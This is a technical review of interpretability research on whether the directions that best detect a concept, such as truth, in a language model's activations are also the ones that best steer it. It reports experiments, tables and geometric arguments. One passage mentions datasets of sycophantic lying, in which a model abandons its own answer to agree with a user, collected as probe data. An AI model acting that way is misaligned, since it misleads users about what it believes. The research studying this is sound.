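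### Probes trained only on sensitive directions

If part of a probe direction has little effect on the output, removing that part should improve steering. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged *G* over their examples and over the next few output positions, and kept the 128 most sensitive directions. They trained an ordinary logistic probe but projected its weights back onto these directions after every training step. They call the result a causal probe.

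They steered text from 16 neutral openings and scored it for fluency and expression of the concept. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. So a direction that detects the concept almost as well as the best probe can be much better for steering. Part of the usual gap between detecting and steering seems to arise because probes gain a little accuracy by using information that barely affects the output.

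However, causal probes often performed about as well as the mean difference, which needs no Jacobians. Restricting a probe to 128 directions also limits overfitting, and a ridge penalty alone was enough to make Emneby and colleagues' birth-year probe affect the output. Comparing causal probes with a probe restricted to the 128 directions in which the activations vary most would show how much of the improvement is due to sensitivity.

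### One direction or one per context

The success of averaged vectors is compatible with best pushes that have cosines below 0.2 across contexts. If many vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of ρ with one another, their average has a squared length of about ρ and a dot product of about ρ with each of them, so its cosine with each is about √ρ. For ρ = 0.2 this is 0.45, so a single fixed vector can share a substantial component with the best push in every context, even though any two of those pushes are nearly orthogonal. In early layers, where ρ is close to zero, no fixed vector comes close to most of the best pushes.

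Averaging keeps the effects that a direction has in most texts and loses those that differ in sign between texts or occur rarely. In the one-neuron example, if the neuron is active in half of all texts, the average gradient is (2.5, 0.5). Based on this average, a push along (1, 1) should raise the log-odds by 3, but the actual effect is 6 in texts where the neuron is active and 0 where it stays inactive. The average is a reasonable summary for a general description of the model, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model used a fact in one answer needs the gradient for that text.

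Even that gradient can be wrong about larger pushes. Suppose the neuron's input is −0.5, just below its threshold. The gradient predicts that a push along (1, 1) will have no effect, but the push raises the input to 1.5, which increases the log-odds by 4.5. Attention can change just as abruptly when a push makes a head attend to a different word. The good agreement between predicted and measured KL divergence is reassuring, but that test used random directions. The agreement may be worse for steering vectors, which are chosen to have specific effects.

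The idea that a network reads each concept along one fixed direction fits single components better than the whole network. A neuron's read-in weights are the same in every text, but how much its response affects the output depends on the context, so the weighted sum of all neurons' read-in weights changes direction. Shafran and Geva's cosines are only indirect evidence of how much it changes, because they compare the best pushes rather than the gradients, and the inverse of *G* also differs between contexts. To check a probe, we could compute its cosine with the gradient separately for each text and report the whole spread, because an average of 0.3 could come from 0.3 in every text or from 0.9 in a third of them and zero in the rest.

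## Truth directions: whether the best detector is the best steering vector

Researchers have compared detecting and steering more thoroughly for truth than for any other concept. A probe that detects when a model's activations represent its own statement as false could serve as a lie detector, and a vector that reliably pushes the model towards true answers could make it more honest.

In most experiments, the direction that detects truth best is not the one that steers best. There are three main explanations. First, according to Haufe and colleagues' argument about filters and patterns, the best probe differs from the mean difference because it also cancels noise. Second, a model may have several truth directions, and a probe may combine some that affect the model's answers with others that don't. Third, the labels may track something other than truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds,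 in which case neither vector is a truth direction.

Kenneth Li and colleagues published an early comparison in 2023. Their method, inference-time intervention, shifts a model's activations along a truth direction while the model answers questions. They tried both the weights of trained probes and the mean difference as the direction, and found that the mean difference could steer better.

### The 2023 experiments on LLaMA-2

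Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether this result holds for statements unlike those used to find the direction. They wrote sets of simple true and false statements. Each set had one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "*x* is larger than *y*". To locate the relevant information in LLaMA-2, they prompted it to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in single activations from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the activations that moved the answer towards TRUE included those at the end of the statement, on its last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from there.

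Marks and Tegmark's paper is the source of the diagram StefanHex used, in which logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid a second, unrelated feature. Their remedy, mass-mean probing, uses the mean difference δ as the truth direction. It classifies statements like those in the training data with *S*⁻¹δ, where *S* is the covariance within each class. It classifies other kinds of statement, for which *S* may differ, with δ itself.

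For the steering test, the prompt shows two labelled statements and then an unlabelled one about the meaning of a Spanish word. Marks and Tegmark added the truth vector at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. Let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

(*D* after steering − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

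The effect is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if it makes the model call false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. If *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises *D* for false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.75. The table gives the effect for the logistic-regression direction first and the mean difference second.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
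|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no facts | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

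The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean difference steered far better in the 13-billion-parameter model. Its advantage was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the four sets of factual statements, the effect on false statements was 0.68 for the mean difference and 0.58 for logistic regression. On true statements, both effects were close to 1.

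The scaling also favours the mean difference, δ. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same score on that vector's own probe as the average true statement. If φ is the angle between a probe direction and δ, the scaled probe vector is cos φ times as long as δ, and its component along δ is cos² φ times as long. At 60°, the probe vector is half as long as δ and pushes a quarter as far along it. If the effect were proportional to the component along δ, the effects of 0.13 and 0.77 for the city statements would correspond to an angle of about 66°. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the probe vector's weaker push along δ.

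Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, removed this imbalance by making every push as long as the mean difference. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a premise followed by a conclusion, pushed the premise's activations away from truth along each direction, and measured how true the conclusion appeared along the same direction. Conclusions that followed from the premise appeared up to about ten percentage points less likely to be true, and the effect was again smaller for logistic regression than for the mean difference. However, they used each direction both to push the activations and to measure the result, so the comparison doesn't show which direction changes the model's answers most.

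*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces software for this kind of experiment, replicates only part of the original comparison. It repeats the intervention on LLaMA-2-13B with the mean difference from statements about cities and their negations, and reports effects of 0.88 on false statements and 0.98 on true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. It does not report steering with the logistic-regression direction.

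### Two results that noise cancelling does not explain

The last row of the table comes from text that makes no factual claims. Its "true" examples end with the token the model considers most likely, and its "false" examples end with the hundredth most likely. The mean difference between them still moved false statements most of the way to TRUE in both models, probably because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test statements.

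Negated statements help separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. For negated Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text do worse than chance on statement sets of this kind, whereas probes trained on true and false statements in the larger models do not simply follow plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark steered only on statements without negation, so their steering results can't rule out that the vectors mainly make a statement seem more plausible. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would test this directly.

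The other result comes from adding "smaller than" statements to training data that already had "larger than" statements. This made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it cut the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Averaging over both sets cancels the opposing parts and leaves a shorter vector, which may be why it steers less. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets separate along a common direction, and the effect barely changed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent surface features that happen to correlate with truth on one kind of statement, while larger models represent something more general. This favours the explanation that several directions carry truth-related information,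 at least in the smaller model.

### A range of directions between the probe and the mean difference

A comparison of two vectors can show which one steers better, but not whether a vector between them would be better still. Sadeghi and Becker studied a whole range of directions,

*w* ∝ (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹δ

where *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives the covariance-adjusted probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension within each class. In the earlier example with three readers, where τ is 1, the direction is 39° from the mean difference at λ = 0, 22° at λ = τ and 4° at λ = 10τ. In a real model there are fewer examples than dimensions, so *S* has no inverse. The small-λ end is then the part of δ that lies outside the variation within the classes, which is not quite the Fisher discriminant.

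They adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all had the same side effect, which kept a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbed the model more. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering, after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The shared value was small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. This is a fairer comparison than using steering vectors of equal length, although two vectors with the same effect on neutral sentences can still disrupt the actual task by different amounts.

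The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false one. For sentiment, the probe separated positive from negative Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

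In every model and for both concepts, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. In the table, 1 means as strong as the mean difference. The first number in each pair is from the main experiment, and the second is from a control in which the texts for detection and steering matched more closely.

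| Concept and model | Effect of the direction at λ = τ | Effect of the best direction, chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

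In the main experiment, the direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Steering with the mean difference multiplied the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one by about 1.4 to 1.8 (0.33 to 0.60 nats). This will often not be enough to change which answer is more likely.

Simple geometry accounts for much of this result. The directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used these measurements to predict the relative effect at λ = τ, assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the answer. They predicted 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, somewhat above the measured 0.21 and 0.25. The predicted curves also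 peaked in the right region in all six cases. This strongly supports the noise-cancelling explanation, because the directions in this range differ only in how much they adjust for the scatter within the classes.

Gemma fits the prediction less well, with a measured effect of 0.64 against a predicted 0.33. Its mean difference seems to have a large component that neither detects nor steers. For truthfulness, the mean difference separates the classes with an AUROC of only 0.60, but steering along it still works, so a vector can be nearly useless as a detector and still steer well.

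### How robust the separation is

In the main experiment, sentiment seemed to be a partial exception. The best sentiment probes, at τ or 3τ depending on the model, steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But these probes were fitted on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probes to the steering prompts themselves, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. This control also shortened the texts used to fit the probes, so it doesn't completely isolate the cause.

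For truthfulness, the control removed an instruction from the steering prompt and changed how the question and answer were separated. In Gemma, the probe-end direction (λ = τ) then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. It overtook the mean difference because its effect fell less, from about 0.36 to 0.25 nats, while the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. Even with this control, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

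Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions instead of fourteen. They counted the two tasks as separate if the best range for steering, including near-ties, lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for detection, even if the ranges overlapped. This held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 the ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer. The separation also held when they rotated the activation towards a direction instead of adding a vector, in the four cases where rotation could reach the required side effect.

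Layer depth matters much more for steering than for detection. In Llama, steering with the mean difference moved the truthfulness margin by 0.455 nats at layer 10 but only 0.011 at layer 28, where the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.94. As in the late layers of Othello-GPT, the information apparently stays readable in layers after the components that use it. Neither a probe direction nor a mean difference would steer effectively at that depth.

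### Carrying probes and steering vectors to another model

Different models have different activation spaces, so using one model's direction in another requires a map between them. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps, plus a constant offset, to the activations of each pair of models on neutral text, without truth or sentiment labels. A steering vector is a displacement, so they multiplied it by the linear map from the source model to the target. A probe assigns a score to an activation, so using it on the target requires mapping the target's activation back to the source model and applying the original probe there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map.

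Three models give six ordered pairs, or twelve cases across the two concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 cases. However, when AUROC is close to 1, it falls little even if the classes become less separated. The probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, and by this measure they kept more than the mean differences in 9 of the 12 cases.

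Sadeghi and Becker classified only 3 of the 12 cases by criteria they had set in advance and left the other 9 as inconclusive. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts poorly, explaining 13% to 47% of the variance, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps. The results therefore only suggest that these models are more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

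The controls gave a clearer result. When the researchers transferred a probe into Gemma as if it were a displacement, the probe kept at most 17% of its advantage over chance. Gemma's mean difference hardly steered the other models when transferred as if it were a probe, but when transferred as a displacement it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. The distinction between a scoring rule and a displacement is easy to ignore within one model, but it has large practical consequences for transfer between models.

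### Whether there is a single truth direction

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that one direction can represent truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have many truth directions, some of which work for almost every kind of statement and others for only one. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added cases of sycophantic lying, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user, and cases in which a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against what the user expected.

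In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four but were close to chance on the two added kinds. A probe trained on all seven kinds worked well on all of them. So when a probe fails to transfer, there may still be a general direction that the probe did not find.

Angles between the probes are just as hard to interpret. A probe for definitions detected true empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99, although the ordinary cosine between most of these truth probes is near zero. The activations vary along fewer than about 100 to 200 of 8,192 dimensions, and probes can differ in the remaining dimensions without changing their scores much. Ying and colleagues therefore used a cosine that takes the covariance Σ of the test activations into account:

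*w*₁ · Σ*w*₂ / √((*w*₁ · Σ*w*₁)(*w*₂ · Σ*w*₂))

This quantity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This result is not very surprising, because the quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores follow those of an accurate probe must be fairly accurate too. But the result does show that nearly perpendicular probes can read the same information.

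Removing directions gives better evidence that there are several truth directions. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of truth, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of these kinds. New probes trained on what was left could still detect one kind of truth well but were mostly near chance on the others.

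They tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. They shifted the output of a middle layer along each direction and measured the change in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities (correct minus wrong). Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong one more. The domain-specific directions that worked mainly made the wrong answer less likely.

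Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. But the general probe's training data included sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The general direction may therefore have failed on factual questions because it contained some of the sycophancy direction. The effects are also very small, since a change of 0.05 in log-probability changes the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by only about 5%.

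All the directions in this experiment came from probes, so the result supports the explanation that a probe can mix several truth directions, but it is not evidence for or against noise cancelling. Steering along a mean difference over all the domains would have shown whether the general direction failed because of how the probe was fitted or because the domains were mixed.

### What the labels track

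A direction fitted to true and false statements may respond to other things that differ between them. Schouten and colleagues tested this by changing the context, with one set of prompts that asked a school science question, gave relevant facts as premises, and then called one of the answers correct or incorrect. A logistic-regression probe for Llama-2-7B, trained without premises, gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 of being true when they stood alone. With relevant premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. The direction therefore responds to evidence in the text as well as to stored facts.

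But it also responds to premises that should make no difference. Unrelated premises changed the probability 0.90 times as much as relevant ones, and premises made of random characters changed it 1.04 times as much. These ratios don't account for the sign of the change, so irrelevant text may shift individual scores up and down without creating a consistent bias. When the training data included premises, the ratios fell to 0.58 and 0.52.

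Sensitivity to irrelevant text suggests that the labels capture only part of what moves the activations along these directions. Pushing along either the mean difference or the probe direction may therefore change how the model responds to the context as well as whether it treats a statement as true. This sensitivity doesn't by itself explain why the mean difference steers better than the probe, because both come from the same labels.

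### Probe directions that do steer

The largest result in favour of trained directions comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also included statements about invented names, such as a city that doesn't exist, which a model should have no basis for classifying as true or false. Their probe, sAwMIL, uses every token of a statement and learns which ones carry the signal. It has separate classifiers for true, false and neither.

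One experiment tested directions on sentences cut off just before the words that make them true or false, such as "The city of Riga is in". It shifted the last activation forwards or backwards along a direction and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. A direction's score is the extra effect on the correct ending, divided by the unexplained variation. The learned "true" direction scored 0.439 and the mean difference scored 0.155. A direction from another trained probe, which allows for negation, scored 0.411, although that probe did not generalise well to new kinds of statement.

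This appears to contradict the earlier experiments, but the tests differ in several ways. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's NIE is a different quantity from Marks and Tegmark's. It records the size of the extra effect but not its sign, so a push that made the correct ending less likely could also score well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also pushed the activation before the model had processed the whole statement, whereas the mean difference came from the ends of finished statements. Their mean-difference probe scores statements with *S*⁻¹δ, so the result counts against the mean difference as a steering vector only if the intervention used δ itself.

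The choice of token may matter as much as the choice of vector. The learned probe could give most weight to the words that decide whether the statement is true, which are close to where the push was applied. It was also trained to separate true statements from those about invented names, so features that true and false statements share with meaningless ones were less useful to it. On this reading, the result favours the explanation that ordinary labels track something besides truth.

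Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, and they conclude that truth needs more than one axis. Part of this result follows from their design. If the averages of three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions that separate each class from the other two have a pairwise cosine of −0.5, even if every classifier is perfect.

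Sadeghi and Becker found a simpler case in which a learned direction can steer a model. They asked their three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and collected six answers per question. They fitted a probe to separate the questions with at least one correct answer from those with none. Steering towards "no correct answer" made the models abstain more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Abstentions on these questions rose by 32 percentage points in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma with the probe direction, and by 44, 30 and 18 with the mean difference.

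The labels may explain why the two vectors did almost equally well in Qwen and Gemma. The model had abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions without a correct answer, so the label mostly recorded what the model was about to do. Stein's lemma suggests that a probe trained on such a label will point roughly along the network's average gradient.

Even the mean difference raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 percentage points when a model had given the same wrong answer at least four times in five samples. Random directions with the same side effect also shifted the inconsistent answers by 1 to 9 points, so some of those answers were easy to change by steering in any direction.

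## Whether an angle or an intervention shows which direction is used

In the truth experiments, the best detectors and the best steering vectors were different but related. Some researchers expect no relation between the directions from which a fact can be read and the directions the network uses. On this view, even a perfect probe is no evidence that the network uses the probe's direction, and anyone who thinks the two directions match has to show it.

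### The case for expecting no relation

A least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹*c*, which depends only on the activations and the labels. How strongly the output depends on a direction is a matter of gradients. Fadnavis and colleagues summarise the gradients in a matrix *G*, the average of *gg*ᵀ over many texts, where *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If activations vary equally in all directions, then to a first approximation removing the component along a unit vector changes the output most when that vector is the leading eigenvector of *G*. The probe points the same way only if

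*G*Σ⁻¹*c* = λΣ⁻¹*c*

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *G*. Fitting a probe does nothing to bring this about, because it never uses the gradients.

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so we should expect a large angle between two directions unless something aligns them. In Pythia 1.4B, a date probe worked even before training, but a subspace whose removal harmed date arithmetic appeared only as training went on.

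The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing makes the directions align, because training and, for some labels, Stein's lemma give reasons to expect alignment. We can therefore use the argument only to decide what to assume before an experiment.

### Date arithmetic

Fadnavis and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?", and the model answered 42% correctly. They fitted a ridge probe to the layer 1 activations to predict the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, an encoding that puts 31 December next to 1 January. The probe explained 98% of the variance.

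At the same layer, they searched for the four-dimensional subspace whose removal most damaged the answers. They call this distributed alignment search (DAS), although DAS usually learns from swapping activations between prompts, not from removing them. They then measured the readout–mediator angle, the average of the principal angles between the probe's subspace (the readout) and the causal subspace (the mediator).

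To judge this angle, we need to know what chance would give. As in the comparison of probes with attention heads, a random direction has on average *k*/*d* of its squared length in a *k*-dimensional subspace. The chance angle between two such subspaces is therefore approximately

arccos(√(*k*/*d*))

For *k* = 4 and *d* = 2304, the square root is 1/24 and the angle is 87.6°. The paper compares its main results with 88.3°, which is the value for *k* = 2. The formula also gives a slightly low angle, because it uses the root mean square of the cosines, which is larger than their average. In simulations with *k* = 4, random subspaces were on average 88.0° from the causal subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.3°. The probe was at 87.9°, so it was no closer than chance whichever baseline we use.

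| Subspace removed | Average angle to the causal subspace | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0° | 0.04 |
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Four leading principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Four leading gradient directions | 85.3° | 5 to 6 |
| Causal subspace | 0° | 42 |

Removing one probe's subspace usually leaves other directions from which a probe could read the same fact, so a small effect is weak evidence that the answers don't depend on that fact. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried LEACE, which is intended to erase everything a linear probe could find, and accuracy rose by one point. This is better evidence that the answers did not depend on the date information that linear probes can read at this layer.

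The results were similar in three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where removing the causal subspace caused a drop of 44 to 51 points. Angles were also about 88° in two further tasks, single-digit addition and moving along a number line, but these were tested on only 25 and 60 prompts, respectively. A regression with 2,304 inputs can fit any labels for 25 prompts, so the perfect fit reported for addition means little unless it also holds on new prompts.

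### What the angle misses

In the table, a smaller angle to the causal subspace does not mean that removing a subspace did more damage. Removing the leading principal components did about three times as much harm as removing the gradient directions, even though the principal components are further from the causal subspace.

The reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that if the output depends only on the causal subspace, the average squared change in the output after a removal is at most

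*L*²σ²(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ*ₖ*)

where *L* limits how quickly the output can change and σ² is the variance in each direction. The proof assumes that this variance is the same in all directions. But when they averaged the activations for each of the 365 dates, the averages varied mainly in about 12 of the 2,304 dimensions. Suppose the activation typically has a component of 50 along some direction, and the network reads another direction that has a cosine of 0.06 with it. Removing the component changes what the network reads by 3, which could be more than the concept itself contributes. An angle close to chance therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction has no effect. For the date probe, the evidence comes from the removal experiments, and the angle adds little.

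Removing the causal subspace took away 19% of the activation's length, compared with 3% for the probe and 4% for a random subspace. Afterwards, none of the model's answers began with a number. The SAE features most aligned with the subspace respond to forms of "to be", which appear in the questions' phrasing. The removal may therefore have erased the information that the answer should be a number, rather than disrupting the model's calculation of the duration.

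However, removing the same subspace caused no errors on 160 addition and counting prompts, and lowered accuracy by 10 points on 80 subtraction-like prompts. On date comparisons with different wording, it lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%. So the subspace matters mostly for questions like those used to find it. The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because the probe predicts a date, while the model has to give the difference between two dates. Fadnavis and colleagues do not list duration among their probe targets.

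Estimation errors can also make an angle larger. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) estimated mean differences for Gemma 2 2B separately from each half of a set of 250 prompt pairs, and the cosines between the two estimates were only 0.62 to 0.90. For GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, the cosines were at least 0.96. If the errors in the two halves are independent, each Gemma estimate's cosine with the true mean difference is about the square root of the cosine between the halves, or 0.79 to 0.95. Errors of this size could reduce a true cosine of 0.5 to 0.4, but not to 0.04.

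The strongest evidence that readable and used directions are sometimes related comes from arithmetic in larger models. Activations vary periodically with the number they represent, and *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares the directions of these periodic patterns with subspaces found by DAS. They overlapped more than expected by chance, with an average squared cosine of 13.1% in Llama 3.1-8B (an angle of about 69°) and 2.6% in Gemma 4-12B (about 81°). Intervening on only the DAS directions closest to the patterns reproduced most of the whole subspace's effect in Llama, but less than half of it in Gemma. Readable and used directions can thus be related even when the angle between them is large, and the strength of the relation differs between models.

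### Invented entities and output format

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a case where a model detects something but fails to act on it. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time, even though a logistic probe separated questions about 50 invented entities from questions about 50 real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

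They built the refusal direction from the unembedding, by averaging the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They then compared it with two detectors:

- One was the mean difference between the activations for invented and real entities. It had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse less often.
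- The other also came from the unembedding. It averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There" and subtracted those for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". It had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

Both detectors separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11, so there is no single "detection direction" whose angle with the refusal direction we could measure. Galeone and colleagues call the distance between detecting and controlling the "detection–intervention gap". In four models, they found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the unembedding-based detector and the refusal direction. In Gemma 2-2B, this cosine was the same before and after instruction tuning.

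Much of this consistency may come from the token lists. In both lists, "I" counts in favour and "The" counts against, while "It" counts in favour of caution but against refusal. If the rows of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. That value would be the same in any such model, whatever it had learned about invented entities.

To narrow the gap, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detector towards the refusal direction by 15°:

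cos 15° × detector + sin 15° × (part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector)

The weights are 0.97 and 0.26. Adding this vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for 30 questions with more plausible inventions. Among 55 questions about real things, it caused one wrong refusal.

However, this test compared the rotated vector only with no steering. In an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the unrotated detector and 90% with the rotated one. The last two results differ by one question, and rotations from 30° to 90° gave refusal rates of 80% to 90%. The rotated vector clearly steers the model, but the experiments don't show that it works because of the rotation.

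Output format was the successful case. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped it in a code block. Galeone and colleagues took the unembedding row for an opening brace and subtracted the row for the marker that starts a code block. Adding this vector at layers 20 to 25 removed the code block in every test, while none of 100 random directions had any effect on the format. The vector also distinguished activations that led to a code block from those that did not.

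This success comes partly from building the vector as a difference between two unembedding rows. Near the last layer, such a vector both detects and changes what the model is about to write. It is much easier for one vector to do both when the concept is the next token than when the concept is whether a country exists.

Even here, a mean difference fitted to the activations was nearly perpendicular to the vector that worked. Measured this way, the cosine is close to zero both for the format, which is easy to steer, and for made-up answers, which are not. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They suggest checking instead whether the vector that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format vector detected the format almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

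### The subspace illusion

Angles are a poor guide to which direction a network uses, but searching for directions by their effects can also mislead. Researchers often do this by training a direction until swaps along it change the output as desired, as in the birth-year experiment. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can produce the right output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

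Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later weight reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but a later component reads it and raises the log-odds of some answer by 4 for each unit. So the feature has no effect on the answer through this activation. The table shows what happens when we start from (−1, 0) and swap in parts of (1, 0).

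| What we swap | New activation | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | +4 |

The two activations have components of −0.71 and 0.71 along the diagonal. Replacing −0.71 with 0.71 adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the activation. The network doesn't read the first entry, but that entry determines the size of a change that also alters the second entry, so the output changes as if the network had used the feature.

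*An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, a forum post about the same work, describes a real example from the task with John and Mary. Swapping along one direction in a feed-forward layer strongly changed the predicted names, but swapping the whole layer did not. This can happen in feed-forward layers because many directions don't affect their output. If a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its write-out weights map at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activation space to zero.

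Removing a direction can have the same problem. Removing the diagonal component from (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5) and changes the log-odds by 2. A search for the most damaging subspace could therefore find one that combines a large but unused part of the activation with a rarely active direction that disrupts the output. This may have happened in the date experiment, where the causal subspace contained an unusually large part of the activation. Replacing the component with its average instead of zero, and comparing the damage with the damage from other removals of the same size, would make this explanation easier to rule out.

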